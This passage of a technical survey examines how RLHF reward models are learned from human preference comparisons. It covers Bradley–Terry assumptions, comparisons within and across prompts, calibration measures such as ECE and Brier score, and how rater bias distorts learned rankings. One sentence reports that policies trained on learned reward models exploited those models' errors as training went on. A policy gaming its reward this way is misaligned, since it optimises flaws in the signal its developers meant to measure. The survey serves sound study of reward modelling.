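| Choosing between whole models | Ratios of gaps, within and between prompts | None |
| One cut-off for all prompts | Order of outputs across prompts | None, if the developer sets the cut-off on the same scores |

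An agent whose actions have uncertain results also needs to know how large the differences in reward are. The choice between a guaranteed middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst depends on how far the middling outcome's reward is from the other two. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when results are uncertain.

### Is order enough?

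Sun and colleagues say that predicting the order of responses correctly is enough. They add that predicting preference probabilities accurately is potentially a harder problem, and compare reward models to neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though they are overconfident. Their argument explicitly concerns optimisation by sampling and similar problems of picking the best option. It doesn't extend to the penalised objective, which depends on the reward gaps.

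Whitfill and Slocum argue that knowing which response is preferred, but not by how much, is insufficient even for choosing between two finished models. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B has slightly better style on two others, each worth 0.2. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far better overall. They prove that no method using only the direction of each preference can always select the best model. In the proof, two models each win on one prompt, and two possible developers agree about both winners but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers would produce identical labels, so any method must select the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

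The theorem concerns labels without noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the spelling correction's gap of 0.2 gives a 55% majority and the medical correction's gap of 100 gives virtual unanimity, so we could tell from enough noisy labels that the medical correction matters more. Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice frequencies are a poor measure of importance, since nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. In the product βΔ, the spelling mistake has a small Δ but a large β, because raters see it very reliably. This objection seems right to me against any method that relies on frequencies. The instability near p = 1 strengthens it, because even if β were constant, gaps of 10 and 100 would both look unanimous in any realistic dataset.

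Their statistical evidence against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. They asked people how much they would pay for one answer over another, and found that the amounts were more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution only for rater error on a given pair, and the amounts also reflect how the gap varies from pair to pair.

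Two of their experiments indicate how much it can matter to know the strength of each preference. In one, people compared two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. A method that used the stated strength of each preference favoured the model the person preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO, which used only the direction. The two methods disagreed in just 48 cases, so direction was usually enough, but in those 48 the method that used strength was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

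In the other experiment, a public reward model supplied the true rewards. Training on the exact gaps produced 50% more average reward than training with DPO on their signs. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of exact gaps over ordinary preference data, because the signs contained none of the errors that would have given DPO some information about the sizes of the gaps.

Razin and colleagues raise a different objection to relying on order, which is that training can be slow even when the scores order the outputs perfectly. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the outputs it produces, so if these scores are nearly equal, each training step changes the policy very little. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores for outputs from the initial policy.

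Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model in place of the true reward. One of their reward functions kept the true order of all outputs but moved their scores closer together. After they put all the reward functions on a common scale, this one had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. It raised true reward more slowly than less accurate models, although none of the five ordered more than 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly.

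A reward model that reproduces the true gaps isn't necessarily the best one to train on. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on one of the learned reward models worked better for the first couple of epochs than training on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.26. Larger gaps can speed up training whether or not they are accurate. Over longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall, as the policy exploited errors in those models.

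When people have different interests, not knowing the size of their rewards can also reduce their total welfare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that when each annotator makes a single comparison, any rule for turning the comparisons into a policy will, for some rewards, fall short of the best achievable welfare by at least a known factor. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, achieves this bound, so comparisons are still enough to keep the shortfall within that factor.

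A correct ranking is therefore enough for picking among answers to one prompt. But a developer who trains a policy has to trade improvements on some prompts against improvements on others, which requires knowing the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Whether ordinary comparisons provide this information depends on whether β is roughly constant across prompts.

### Comparisons across prompts

Raters could also compare outputs for different prompts, for instance by judging whether a medical answer is better than a limerick written for someone else. Such comparisons would identify the difference between the two prompts' constants, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot identify. They could also correct for reliability that varies between prompts.

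Let A and B be outputs to one prompt, and C and D outputs to another. Suppose that raters have the same reliability β on all comparisons between the two prompts, whatever it is within each. Then

$$\ell_{AC}-\ell_{BC}=\beta\,(r_A-r_B),\qquad \ell_{AD}-\ell_{AC}=\beta\,(r_C-r_D),$$

where ℓ stands for the log odds of preferring the first output to the second. Dividing one equation by the other removes β and leaves the ratio of the two gaps. If 73% prefer A to C, 50% prefer B to C and 88% prefer A to D, both differences in log odds are 1, so the gaps are equal. This holds even if 88% prefer A to B and only 62% prefer C to D because raters find the second subject harder.

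Another reason Sun and colleagues recommend comparisons across prompts is that raters tend to make fewer mistakes on them. Prompts differ in the average reward of their answers, so the reward gap tends to be wider between outputs to different prompts. For example, if β = 1 and rewards within each prompt have a variance of 1, raters are right 72.5% of the time on comparisons within a prompt. If the prompts' average rewards also have a variance of 1, accuracy rises to 77.8% on comparisons across prompts. They prove that accuracy improves on average if raters' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate and rewards within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt.

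Comparing answers to different prompts can make labels more accurate without making them more useful. The extra accuracy comes from differences in the prompts' average rewards, which don't affect the optimal policy. A rater who prefers any answer to an easy question over any answer to a hard one may be right nearly every time but provide little information about which answer to give to either question.

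All of this requires that rewards for different prompts lie on a common scale and that raters judge by it. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) argues that a common scale is plausible for similar prompts, since changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning is unlikely to change which answers are helpful. It adds that the reward function might vary so abruptly between prompts that what a model learns on one doesn't transfer to another. If raters are asked to judge how well each output answers its own prompt, they may prefer a flawless limerick to a good medical answer, and their choices won't reflect how much more an error would matter in the medical answer.

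*WildReward* avoids direct comparisons across prompts by training on users' reactions in real conversations, which it places on one scale for all prompts. It tests the scores by pooling all prompts and measuring how often a response that drew positive feedback outscores one that drew negative feedback. It reports that this training makes scores more consistent across prompts than those of conventional reward models. But a model could do well on this test partly by recognising prompts that usually leave users dissatisfied, without being any better at telling good answers to those prompts from bad ones.

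## What a reward model's confidence measures

If a reward model scores output A 0.4 higher than output B, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference into a probability of 60%, which people often call the model's confidence. This number could mean that 60% of raters would choose A, that A has a 60% chance of being the better output, or that A is slightly better. Training on rater choices directly supports only the first reading. The other two need further assumptions, and the number can be accurate on one reading and badly wrong on another.

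### Raters, order and size

Suppose we know that the preference probability for A is exactly 0.6, meaning that 60% of raters would choose A. If raters' errors are random, so that most raters choose the better output on every pair, then the probability that A is better is 100%. The reward gap is 0.41 if the raters' reliability β is 1. If raters shared a bias, the 60% could have chosen the worse output.

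*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adopts the first reading explicitly, treating p as the preference of the whole population.

In practice, we have to estimate p. Suppose we start out thinking every value of p is equally likely, and then 60% of the raters we ask choose A. The probability that A is better is 73% if we asked 10 raters, 98% if we asked 100, and practically 100% if we asked 1,000. The estimated share of raters who prefer A stays near 60% in all three cases.

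Vote shares are therefore a poor guide to the chance that the majority is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice questions on which 100 votes split 60, 20, 10 and 10. If vote shares were calibrated probabilities of being correct, the leading option would be right on 60% of such questions. But if voters err independently and each is more likely to pick the right answer than any other, an option that leads by 40 votes is almost always right, so 60% greatly understates its chance of being correct. If voters share a misconception, 60% could overstate that chance.

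A reward model has the same two kinds of uncertainty. Statisticians call the randomness of individual choices aleatoric uncertainty, and the model's own ignorance epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only the second. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, gives a standard formula that separates them:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[p_\theta\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

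Here Y is 1 if a rater chooses A and 0 otherwise, and p_θ is the preference probability under one candidate setting θ of the model's parameters. If every plausible setting gives p = 0.6, the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.24. If half the plausible settings give p = 0.2 and half give p = 1, the epistemic term is 0.16 and the aleatoric term is 0.08. In both cases the total is 0.24 and the average prediction is 0.6. But if rater error is random, A is certainly better in the first case and has only an even chance of being better in the second.

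An ordinary reward model outputs only the average, which can't distinguish these cases. The methods in *RewardUQ* also estimate a range for each score. Suppose one model scores two outputs 0.4 and 0, each give or take 0.1. It predicts that 60% of raters will choose the first output, and because the two ranges don't overlap, *RewardUQ* would classify its ordering as confident. Another model scores the outputs 2 and 0, each give or take 1.5. It predicts a higher share, 88%, but its ordering is less certain because the ranges overlap, and the preference probability could be anywhere from 27% to 99%.

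Confidence about which output is better also differs from the size of the gap between them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each output a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. If the model puts all its probability on 6 for A and on 5 for B, A beats B with 100% probability, though the gap is only one point. If it splits A's probability equally between 1 and 9 and puts all of B's on 5, A beats B with 50% probability, though the gap is four points either way.

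### Calibration against raters and against the true order

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the comparisons for which it predicts 70%, the event in question should happen 70% of the time. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compute

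$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{frequency}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, confidence is the bin's average prediction, and frequency is how often the event happened.

A reward model's calibration error depends on which event its confidence is taken to predict. Suppose every pair of outputs has a reward gap of 1, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a reward model has learned this perfectly. It gives the better output a probability of 73% on every pair. A new rater would choose that output 73% of the time, so the calibration error is zero if the event is the rater's choice. If the event is that the output is truly better, the calibration error is 0.27, because that is true of every pair.

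More generally, if a model predicts every pair's preference probability exactly and most raters are right about each pair, the model's calibration error against the true order equals the average rater error rate. If outputs' rewards have a variance of 1 and β = 1, raters are right 72.5% of the time, so the error is 0.275. Multiplying all the scores by a very large constant would push every prediction close to 0 or 1 without changing how any pair is ranked. The error against the true order would fall to almost zero, and the error against raters would rise to about 0.275.

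Preference datasets usually list the chosen output first, so the first output always wins, and only a prediction of 100% would look calibrated. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, therefore count every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. *RewardUQ* does the same.

When each pair is counted in both orders, the average label is exactly one half, so a model that predicts 50% for every pair has zero calibration error even though it can't tell which response raters prefer. Shen and colleagues warn about such trivial predictors, as does *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which describes the Brier score as another common measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. On pairs with a gap of 1, it is 0.25 for a model that always predicts 50% and 0.197 for one that correctly predicts 73%, so it measures the ability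 to distinguish responses as well as calibration. But it doesn't fall to zero even for a model that predicts raters' probabilities perfectly.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts 70% on equal numbers of medical and literary questions, but 90% of raters agree with it on the medical ones and 50% on the literary ones. The bin then looks perfectly calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with weather forecasts that pool two seasons. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some calibration error on a finite test, because of sampling error. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, counting both orders, the calibration error is about 0.02.

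### When random error has the wrong shape

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated against raters and still estimate the size of reward gaps incorrectly when the raters' errors are random but don't follow the logistic curve that the model assumes.

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, except that something flips 10% of the labels regardless of the gap. (Raters who click at random on a fifth of comparisons would have the same effect.) The share of labels that favour the better output is then

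$$q=0.1+0.8\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

For reward gaps of 1, 2 and 4, q is 68%, 80% and 89%. A reward model that learns these shares exactly has score differences of 0.78, 1.42 and 2.05. Since q can't exceed 90%, no score difference can exceed log 9, or 2.20, so a reward gap of 100 would produce a score difference only slightly larger than a gap of 4 does.

In a second case, nobody clicks at random, but half the labels come from raters with β = 2 and half from raters with β = 0.5. The share of labels that favour the better output is the average of σ(2Δ) and σ(0.5Δ). A gap of 1 gives log odds of 1.11, and a gap of 3 gives 2.28, less than the 3.32 it would give if log odds grew in proportion to the gap.

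| True gap | Log odds with 10% flips | Log odds with mixed reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 5.70 |

When careful and careless raters are mixed, the log odds still grow without limit as the reward gap widens. For small gaps, they grow by 1.25 per unit, the average of the two reliabilities. For wide gaps, the careful raters are nearly always right, so almost all errors come from the careless ones and each further unit adds only about 0.5.

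In both cases most labels on every pair still favour the better output, so the scores preserve the true order but distort the relative sizes of the gaps. With 10% of labels flipped, a gap of 4 looks only 2.6 times as large as a gap of 1. A policy trained on these scores would give too little weight to avoiding serious mistakes compared with making small improvements, and multiplying all the scores by a constant can't fix this.

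Testing the model on fresh labels may not reveal the problem. If raters never compare three outputs with one another, a flexible network can match the share of labels on each pair, which makes its calibration error against raters zero. The error shows up only when the gaps have to add up. For example, if three outputs have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and 10% of labels are flipped, the labels on each narrow comparison imply a score difference of 1.42. The difference on the wide comparison should then be 2.83, but its labels imply 2.05. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit has steps of about 1.22. It predicts that raters will choose the better output 77% of the time on the narrow comparisons and 92% on the wide one, while the true shares are 80% and 89%. More labels would not correct the model's underconfidence about raters' choices on narrow gaps or its overconfidence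 on wide ones.

Assuming the wrong noise shape can stretch wide gaps as well as compress them. If raters follow the Thurstone model, whose Gaussian noise has thinner tails than logistic noise, a gap of 1 gives log odds of 1.67 and a gap of 3 gives 6.61, so the wider gap looks four times as large instead of three. *RewardUQ* discusses Gaussian noise in the rewards, added to the logistic noise in the choice. This extra noise smooths the curve of preference probability against reward gap, and as it grows, the probability approaches one half at every gap. If the amount of this noise varies between prompts, the same true gap will produce a large score difference on one prompt and a small one on another.

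### What studies have used as truth

Most published calibration figures for reward models come from benchmarks in which one answer in each pair is labeled better, so they are closer to measuring calibration against the true order than against raters' choices.

In an early example, Shen and colleagues flipped random shares of the training labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy on held-out pairs. The calibration of a model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset appeared to improve. Its calibration error on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers, fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

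Noisy labels can reduce a reward model's calibration error without making it a better model. Flipping 30% of labels confines a perfectly fitted model's predictions to between 30% and 70%, and Shen and colleagues found that predictions clustered around 50% as they added noise. The original model was probably more confident than its accuracy on RewardBench justified, and the noise happened to move its predictions toward 50%. Dividing all its scores by a suitable constant would have done the same without reducing accuracy. A model trained with half the labels flipped would learn nothing, but its calibration error could still fall to zero.

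*RewardUQ* tested more recent models, from the Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It compared four ways of estimating uncertainty. Two methods trained ensembles, either of models or of small additions to a model. Another switched off random parts of a network to see how much its scores changed, and the fourth used the training data to estimate uncertainty in the final layer. The paper again treated RewardBench's choice of the better answer as correct. Calibration error was mostly below 0.10, and no method was clearly best. The smaller models' predictions clustered near 50%, and their predictions further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

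In these results, the labels treated as correct also differ between tuning and testing. The researchers chose each method's settings partly by requiring a calibration error below 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, which were labeled by a language model. A reward model calibrated to those labels may not be calibrated to RewardBench's, even if it ranks outputs equally well on both datasets.

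*RewardUQ* also checked the ranges its methods gave for each preference probability, and found errors typically below 0.04. This measure penalises a range only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so a method can do well by giving very wide ranges. The error therefore has to be read alongside how often the method gives a definite ranking.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* used a different ground truth for the model that rates outputs from 1 to 9. It grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared the model's probabilities with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. On RewardBench, calibration error was 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B before any reward training, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after further training with quality labels. The last improvement is partly expected, because training and testing used the same three categories.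 Although calibration improved in this last step, the model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell slightly, from 91.3% to 88.9%.

*WildReward* reports the lowest error of these studies, 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model called ArmoRM. Error was measured against the known better answer in each pair of RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark that tests whether reward models notice subtle errors. The researchers used half the benchmark to fit a two-parameter formula that converted score margins into probabilities, then tested it on the other half. The result shows that accuracy rose consistently with the score margin. It doesn't show that the raw scores were on the right scale, because the fitting would have corrected a wrong one. The same two parameters also may not suit other kinds of comparison.

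Thies and colleagues evaluated many reward models on RewardBench 2, in which each question has four candidate answers. They converted the four scores into probabilities of being best by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two outputs. Models with low calibration error tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the last two categories because a small slip can ruin an answer.

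A reward model's confidence can also be about whether a single response is good, rather than which of two is better. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that scores a software-engineering agent's attempt at a task, and treats the score as the probability that the attempt is good. The paper argues that miscalibrated scores bias reinforcement learning. If only 60% of the attempts that score 0.8 are good, the policy receives 0.2 too much reward for them on average, and training pushes it to produce more of them.

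Some studies do use rater choices as the ground truth. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a weighted set of reward functions. The set is calibrated if the share of weight on functions that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A, so if 60% of people prefer A, functions with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. The paper measures error by averaging the squared difference between the two shares over individual pairs, so mistakes on different pairs can't cancel as they can in a binned error. Estimating this error well requires several annotators per pair. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares a predicted distribution of scores with repeated human ratings of the same response, and finds that the predicted distribution has multiple peaks more often when people disagree strongly.

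Reward models predict human preferences least well where raters disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between human preference scores and those of a 70-billion-parameter reward model was 0.25 over 500 examples, but 0.11 on the 65% with the most disagreement between annotators. Even a perfect model would show some of this drop, because strongly contested pairs probably differ less in average preference, and smaller differences are harder to detect through the same amount of noise.

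These figures can't be ranked because the studies used different ground truths and different pairs. A model that predicted human raters' preferences perfectly could look poorly calibrated on RewardBench if raters often err on its pairs, and well calibrated if nearly all raters recognize the better answer.

### Using the confidence

To predict raters' choices, a developer needs a reward model calibrated against new choices from the same population. The model can then estimate how contested an answer will be, or how much agreement with new labels to expect. One label per test pair is enough to measure the calibration error, because each confidence bin pools many pairs. The developer doesn't need to know which output is better for this use.

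Choosing pairs to relabel is harder, since a prediction near 50% can mean either that raters are split or that the model lacks relevant data, and further labels help much more in the second case. *RewardUQ* includes a method that estimates uncertainty in the final layer. In its full form, a comparison contributes more information when p(1 − p) is large, and this value is highest at an even split (0.25 at 50%, against 0.09 at 90%). A comparison also contributes more when the network represents the two outputs very differently, so a pair of almost identical answers adds little information even though its predicted split is even.

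Shen and colleagues tested a related idea by training only on pairs with relatively dissimilar responses. Compared with random samples of the same size, these pairs often improved the accuracy of the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five methods, each with randomly and actively chosen comparisons, and reports calibration error for all of them. But calibration error alone can't distinguish disagreement between raters from gaps in the model's knowledge, so a developer choosing pairs also needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

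A reward model can also abstain when its confidence is low. *WildReward* kept only the predictions where the two scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. This retained about half the pairs and raised accuracy to 87%, from 77% or 78% on the whole benchmark, depending on model size. Accuracy on the discarded pairs must therefore have been just under 70%. The researchers suggest passing such pairs to stronger language models, external tools or human experts.

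Passing pairs of outputs with a small reward margin to a single ordinary rater may not help much. If the margin is small because the outputs are close in value, the rater will also be close to guessing. One rater may be enough, though, if the model has missed something that people can easily see.

Checking a pair that a model is more likely to have ordered correctly can be more useful if the reward gap is larger. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.2, and a 90% chance of being right about two that differ by 5. Trusting the model loses an average of 0.08 units of reward on the first pair (0.4 × 0.2) and 0.5 on the second (0.1 × 5), so a check is worth more on the second. To find such pairs, a developer needs both the probability that the order is right and the size of the gap. The predicted share of raters who prefer one output provides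 neither by itself.

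## Systematic bias on hard comparisons

A reward model can recover the true order from noisy choices only if the errors are random, meaning that most raters choose the better output in every pair. Systematic bias can break this condition. If many raters prefer long answers, a worse but longer output can win most of its comparisons, and a reward model trained on those choices learns to prefer it. The risk is greatest on hard comparisons, where the reward gap has little influence on the choice and even a small bias toward the worse output can decide it.

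### Close outputs and hidden differences

Raters may split almost evenly between two summaries because they are about equally good, or between two fluent answers about a drug dose because few raters notice that one has a misplaced decimal point. The Bradley–Terry model treats both splits as small reward gaps.

Xing describes both with one formula for the log odds that a rater chooses the first output:

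$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta+\beta\Delta.$$

The reliability β can now differ from one comparison to the next, and is low when raters rarely notice the difference that matters. The new term η represents raters' tendency to favour one output for reasons other than reward, such as its length, format or position on the screen. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is 0 and β is 1 on every comparison.

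| Comparison | Gap Δ | Reliability β | Pull η | First output chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs close in value | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52% |
| Large difference that raters rarely notice | 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 52% |
| First output much worse but more polished | −5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 52% |

The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory of how people choose when checking the facts takes effort. Xing assumes that a rater weighs the benefit of choosing well against the effort κ needed for each unit of information. The best strategy is then to choose the first output with log odds α + (difference in value)/κ, so β is 1/κ and falls as checking takes more effort. α is the log odds of the rater's overall tendency to choose the first output. A rater who has learned that longer answers are usually better will sensibly lean towards them when checking takes a lot of effort, so a biased rater is not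 necessarily careless. Strictly, this derivation applies to one fixed set of facts at a time, and Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of ordinary labels.

The tilted-bar experiment, which also recorded where people looked, provides some direct evidence for a pull of this kind. At a given true gap, each extra second a participant spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for a full step in the true gap. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

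### Why choices cannot separate reward, attention and bias

With unlimited labels, we would know the log odds ℓ for every pair exactly. Xing proves that this still isn't enough. Pick any rewards v at all, and any values of β that aren't negative. Then set the pull on each pair of outputs i and j to

$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

Substituting this into the formula for the log odds gives ℓ for every pair, so every reward function fits the choices perfectly, including one that reverses the true order.

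For example, if 73% of raters choose the first output, the log odds are 1. The first output could be better by 1, with β = 1 and no pull, or worse by 0.5, with β = 1 and a pull of 1.5. It could also be worse by 5, with β = 0.1 and the same pull of 1.5.

Ruling out bias lets us recover only the order of the rewards. If every η is 0 and β is always positive, the majority choice on each pair is the better output. But β can still take whatever value makes a chosen gap fit the data, so all rewards that agree with the majorities fit equally well. We can no longer recover the ratios of gaps, as we could from chains of comparisons when one link applied to all of them.

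A larger network doesn't help, because the labels are equally likely under all of these explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning a person's rewards and their way of choosing at the same time. They showed that a learner that favours simple joint explanations always has degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour without solving the problem.

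Asking the same people again doesn't help either. People who choose the same side both times, as most did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, may be repeating the same bias.

Some patterns in real datasets are ambiguous in this way. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that the labels in MultiPref favour the output marked B by 1.78 to 1. If the dataset's creators assigned the positions at random, this would suggest a bias of about 0.58 in log odds towards B. If they didn't, the B outputs may instead have been better.

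### When a reward model is confidently wrong

Suppose raters have β = 1 and a bias of 1.5 towards the longer output. The table shows how often they choose the longer output, given how much better or worse it really is.

| Longer output's reward minus the shorter one's | Longer output chosen, no pull | Longer output chosen, pull of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 18% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 73% |
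| 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99% |

At a gap of −0.5, 73% of raters choose the worse output. Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and with 25 labels it is wrong 99.3% of the time. The reward model's score difference settles at 1 in favour of the worse output.

Testing the model on held-out labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal the mistake. The model predicts that 73% of raters will choose the longer output, and 73% do, so its calibration error against rater choices is zero. On a set of pairs like this one, its calibration error against the true order is 0.73, because it gives the worse output a 73% chance of being better and is wrong every time. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't reveal the mistake either, because with plenty of labels the model estimates the preference probability precisely.

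At a gap of −3, the shorter output is still the majority choice despite the pull, but the model's confidence in it is 82% instead of 95%. Bias therefore makes the model underconfident in some correct orderings and overconfident in others. For example, the 88% in the table would be 62% without the pull. Multiplying the scores by a constant can't correct both errors.

Suppose that outputs' rewards have a variance of 1 and that length is unrelated to quality. In about 36% of pairs, the longer output is worse by less than 1.5, so such a pull leads most raters to choose it. Always choosing the output that most raters prefer would lose an average of 0.24 units of reward per comparison, relative to always choosing the better output. Choosing at random would lose 0.56, so the labels are still useful, but collecting more of them would not reduce the loss below 0.24.

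### How the order depends on which pairs raters compare

Raters may be biased on only some comparisons. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. When raters compare A with B or B with C, they fall back on style, which favours the worse output and lowers the log odds of choosing the better one by 1.5. Those log odds are then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. When raters compare A with C, the difference in quality is obvious and style has no effect, so the log odds of choosing C are 2.

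As a result, 62% of raters prefer A to B, 62% prefer B to C, and 88% prefer C to A. No scores can match these majorities, because they form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry loss still finds a best compromise. By symmetry the fitted scores are 0, x and 2x, and the predicted wins for C have to match its observed wins. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, this means

$$\sigma(x)+\sigma(2x)=\sigma(-0.5)+\sigma(2),$$

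which gives x of about 0.36. The fitted order is C, B, A. This is the true order, even though most raters chose the worse output on two of the three pairs.

The result depends on how often raters see the easy pair, A and C.

| Comparisons of A and C, for each comparison of A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
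| 0.1 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

The order reverses completely when raters compare the easy pair less than about 0.32 times as often as each hard pair. At that threshold, C's extra wins over A balance its extra losses to B. C's win rate is 38.1 percentage points above half against A and 12.2 points below half against B, and 12.2/38.1 is about 0.32.

Sun and colleagues advise comparing outputs that are close in reward. This suits random error, but when the error is systematic, it could lead the reward model to rank the outputs in the wrong order. The same risk arises when a developer discards easy comparisons as uninformative or chooses pairs on which the current model predicts an even split.

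More comparisons of an easy pair protect the order in the first example, but they spoil it in Xing's earlier example, where A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There, the majority prefers the better output in every pair, but sampling the pairs equally ranks B above A. Uneven attention alone causes this, since there is no pull on any pair. β is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, which gives log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2 for the better output. The order would be right if raters compared B with C less than about 0.54 times as often as each of the other pairs.

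Xing also proves why sampling has this effect. When the log odds are small, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same as weighted least squares. It finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, weighting each pair's squared error by how often raters compared that pair. If some set of scores matches all the log odds exactly, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, they affect how closely the scores match each pair.

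### What a cycle test can detect

We can check whether any scores match the preference probabilities exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds around any loop of comparisons sum to zero, and Xing proves that if every loop sums to zero, matching scores exist. To find them, we give one output a score of 0 and compute any other output's score by adding up the log odds along a path between them. All paths give the same answer because any two of them form a loop.

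In the example with biased adjacent pairs, the log odds around the loop sum to 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3. In Xing's example, they sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. To measure the problem across many loops, Xing fits scores by weighted least squares and calculates the share of the total squared log odds that the fitted scores don't explain. If all pairs are sampled equally, this cyclic share is 67% in the first example and 31% in the second.

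Xing found that this cyclic share was 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena data, against an expected 2.5% (p = 0.008). Xing started from 57,477 votes on 64 language models, dropped ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, with 43 independent loops. The excess remained when the minimum was 50 or 200 votes (p = 0.046 and 0.008). No single triangle of models stood out, so the evidence comes from the overall excess.

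The effect is also small. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed vote shares, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits remain after allowing for sampling noise.

The test assumes a logistic link, and it also has a problem with pooling, which Xing acknowledges. Each vote share combines many prompts and many people, and this alone can produce a nonzero loop sum. The earlier mix of unbiased raters with β = 2 and β = 0.5 gave log odds of 1.11 at a gap of 1 and 1.79 at a gap of 2. For three outputs spaced one unit apart, the loop sum is therefore 1.11 + 1.11 − 1.79 = 0.43, although each group on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Uneven attention to particular comparisons could explain the Arena result, but so could people who differ in reliability or prompts that favour different models.

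Passing the cycle test is even less informative. Some biases give each output a fixed appeal b that is unrelated to its reward, so the pull on a pair is b_i − b_j. If β is constant, the scores βr + b then fit every comparison, and the log odds sum to zero around every loop. In the earlier example with true rewards 0, 1 and 2, suppose style gives each output 1.5 less appeal than the one before. The log odds for the better output are then −0.5 on both adjacent pairs and −1 on the outer pair. Scores of 0, −0.5 and −1 fit perfectly, so the comparisons pass the cycle test even though the order is completely reversed, however often raters compare each pair.

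Most reward-modelling datasets, with one pair of outputs per prompt, contain no loops to test.

### Measurements of bias on difficult tasks

Measuring bias requires comparisons with a known right answer. Researchers have built some by asking for outputs of different quality, inserting errors, or using images that specialists have already diagnosed.

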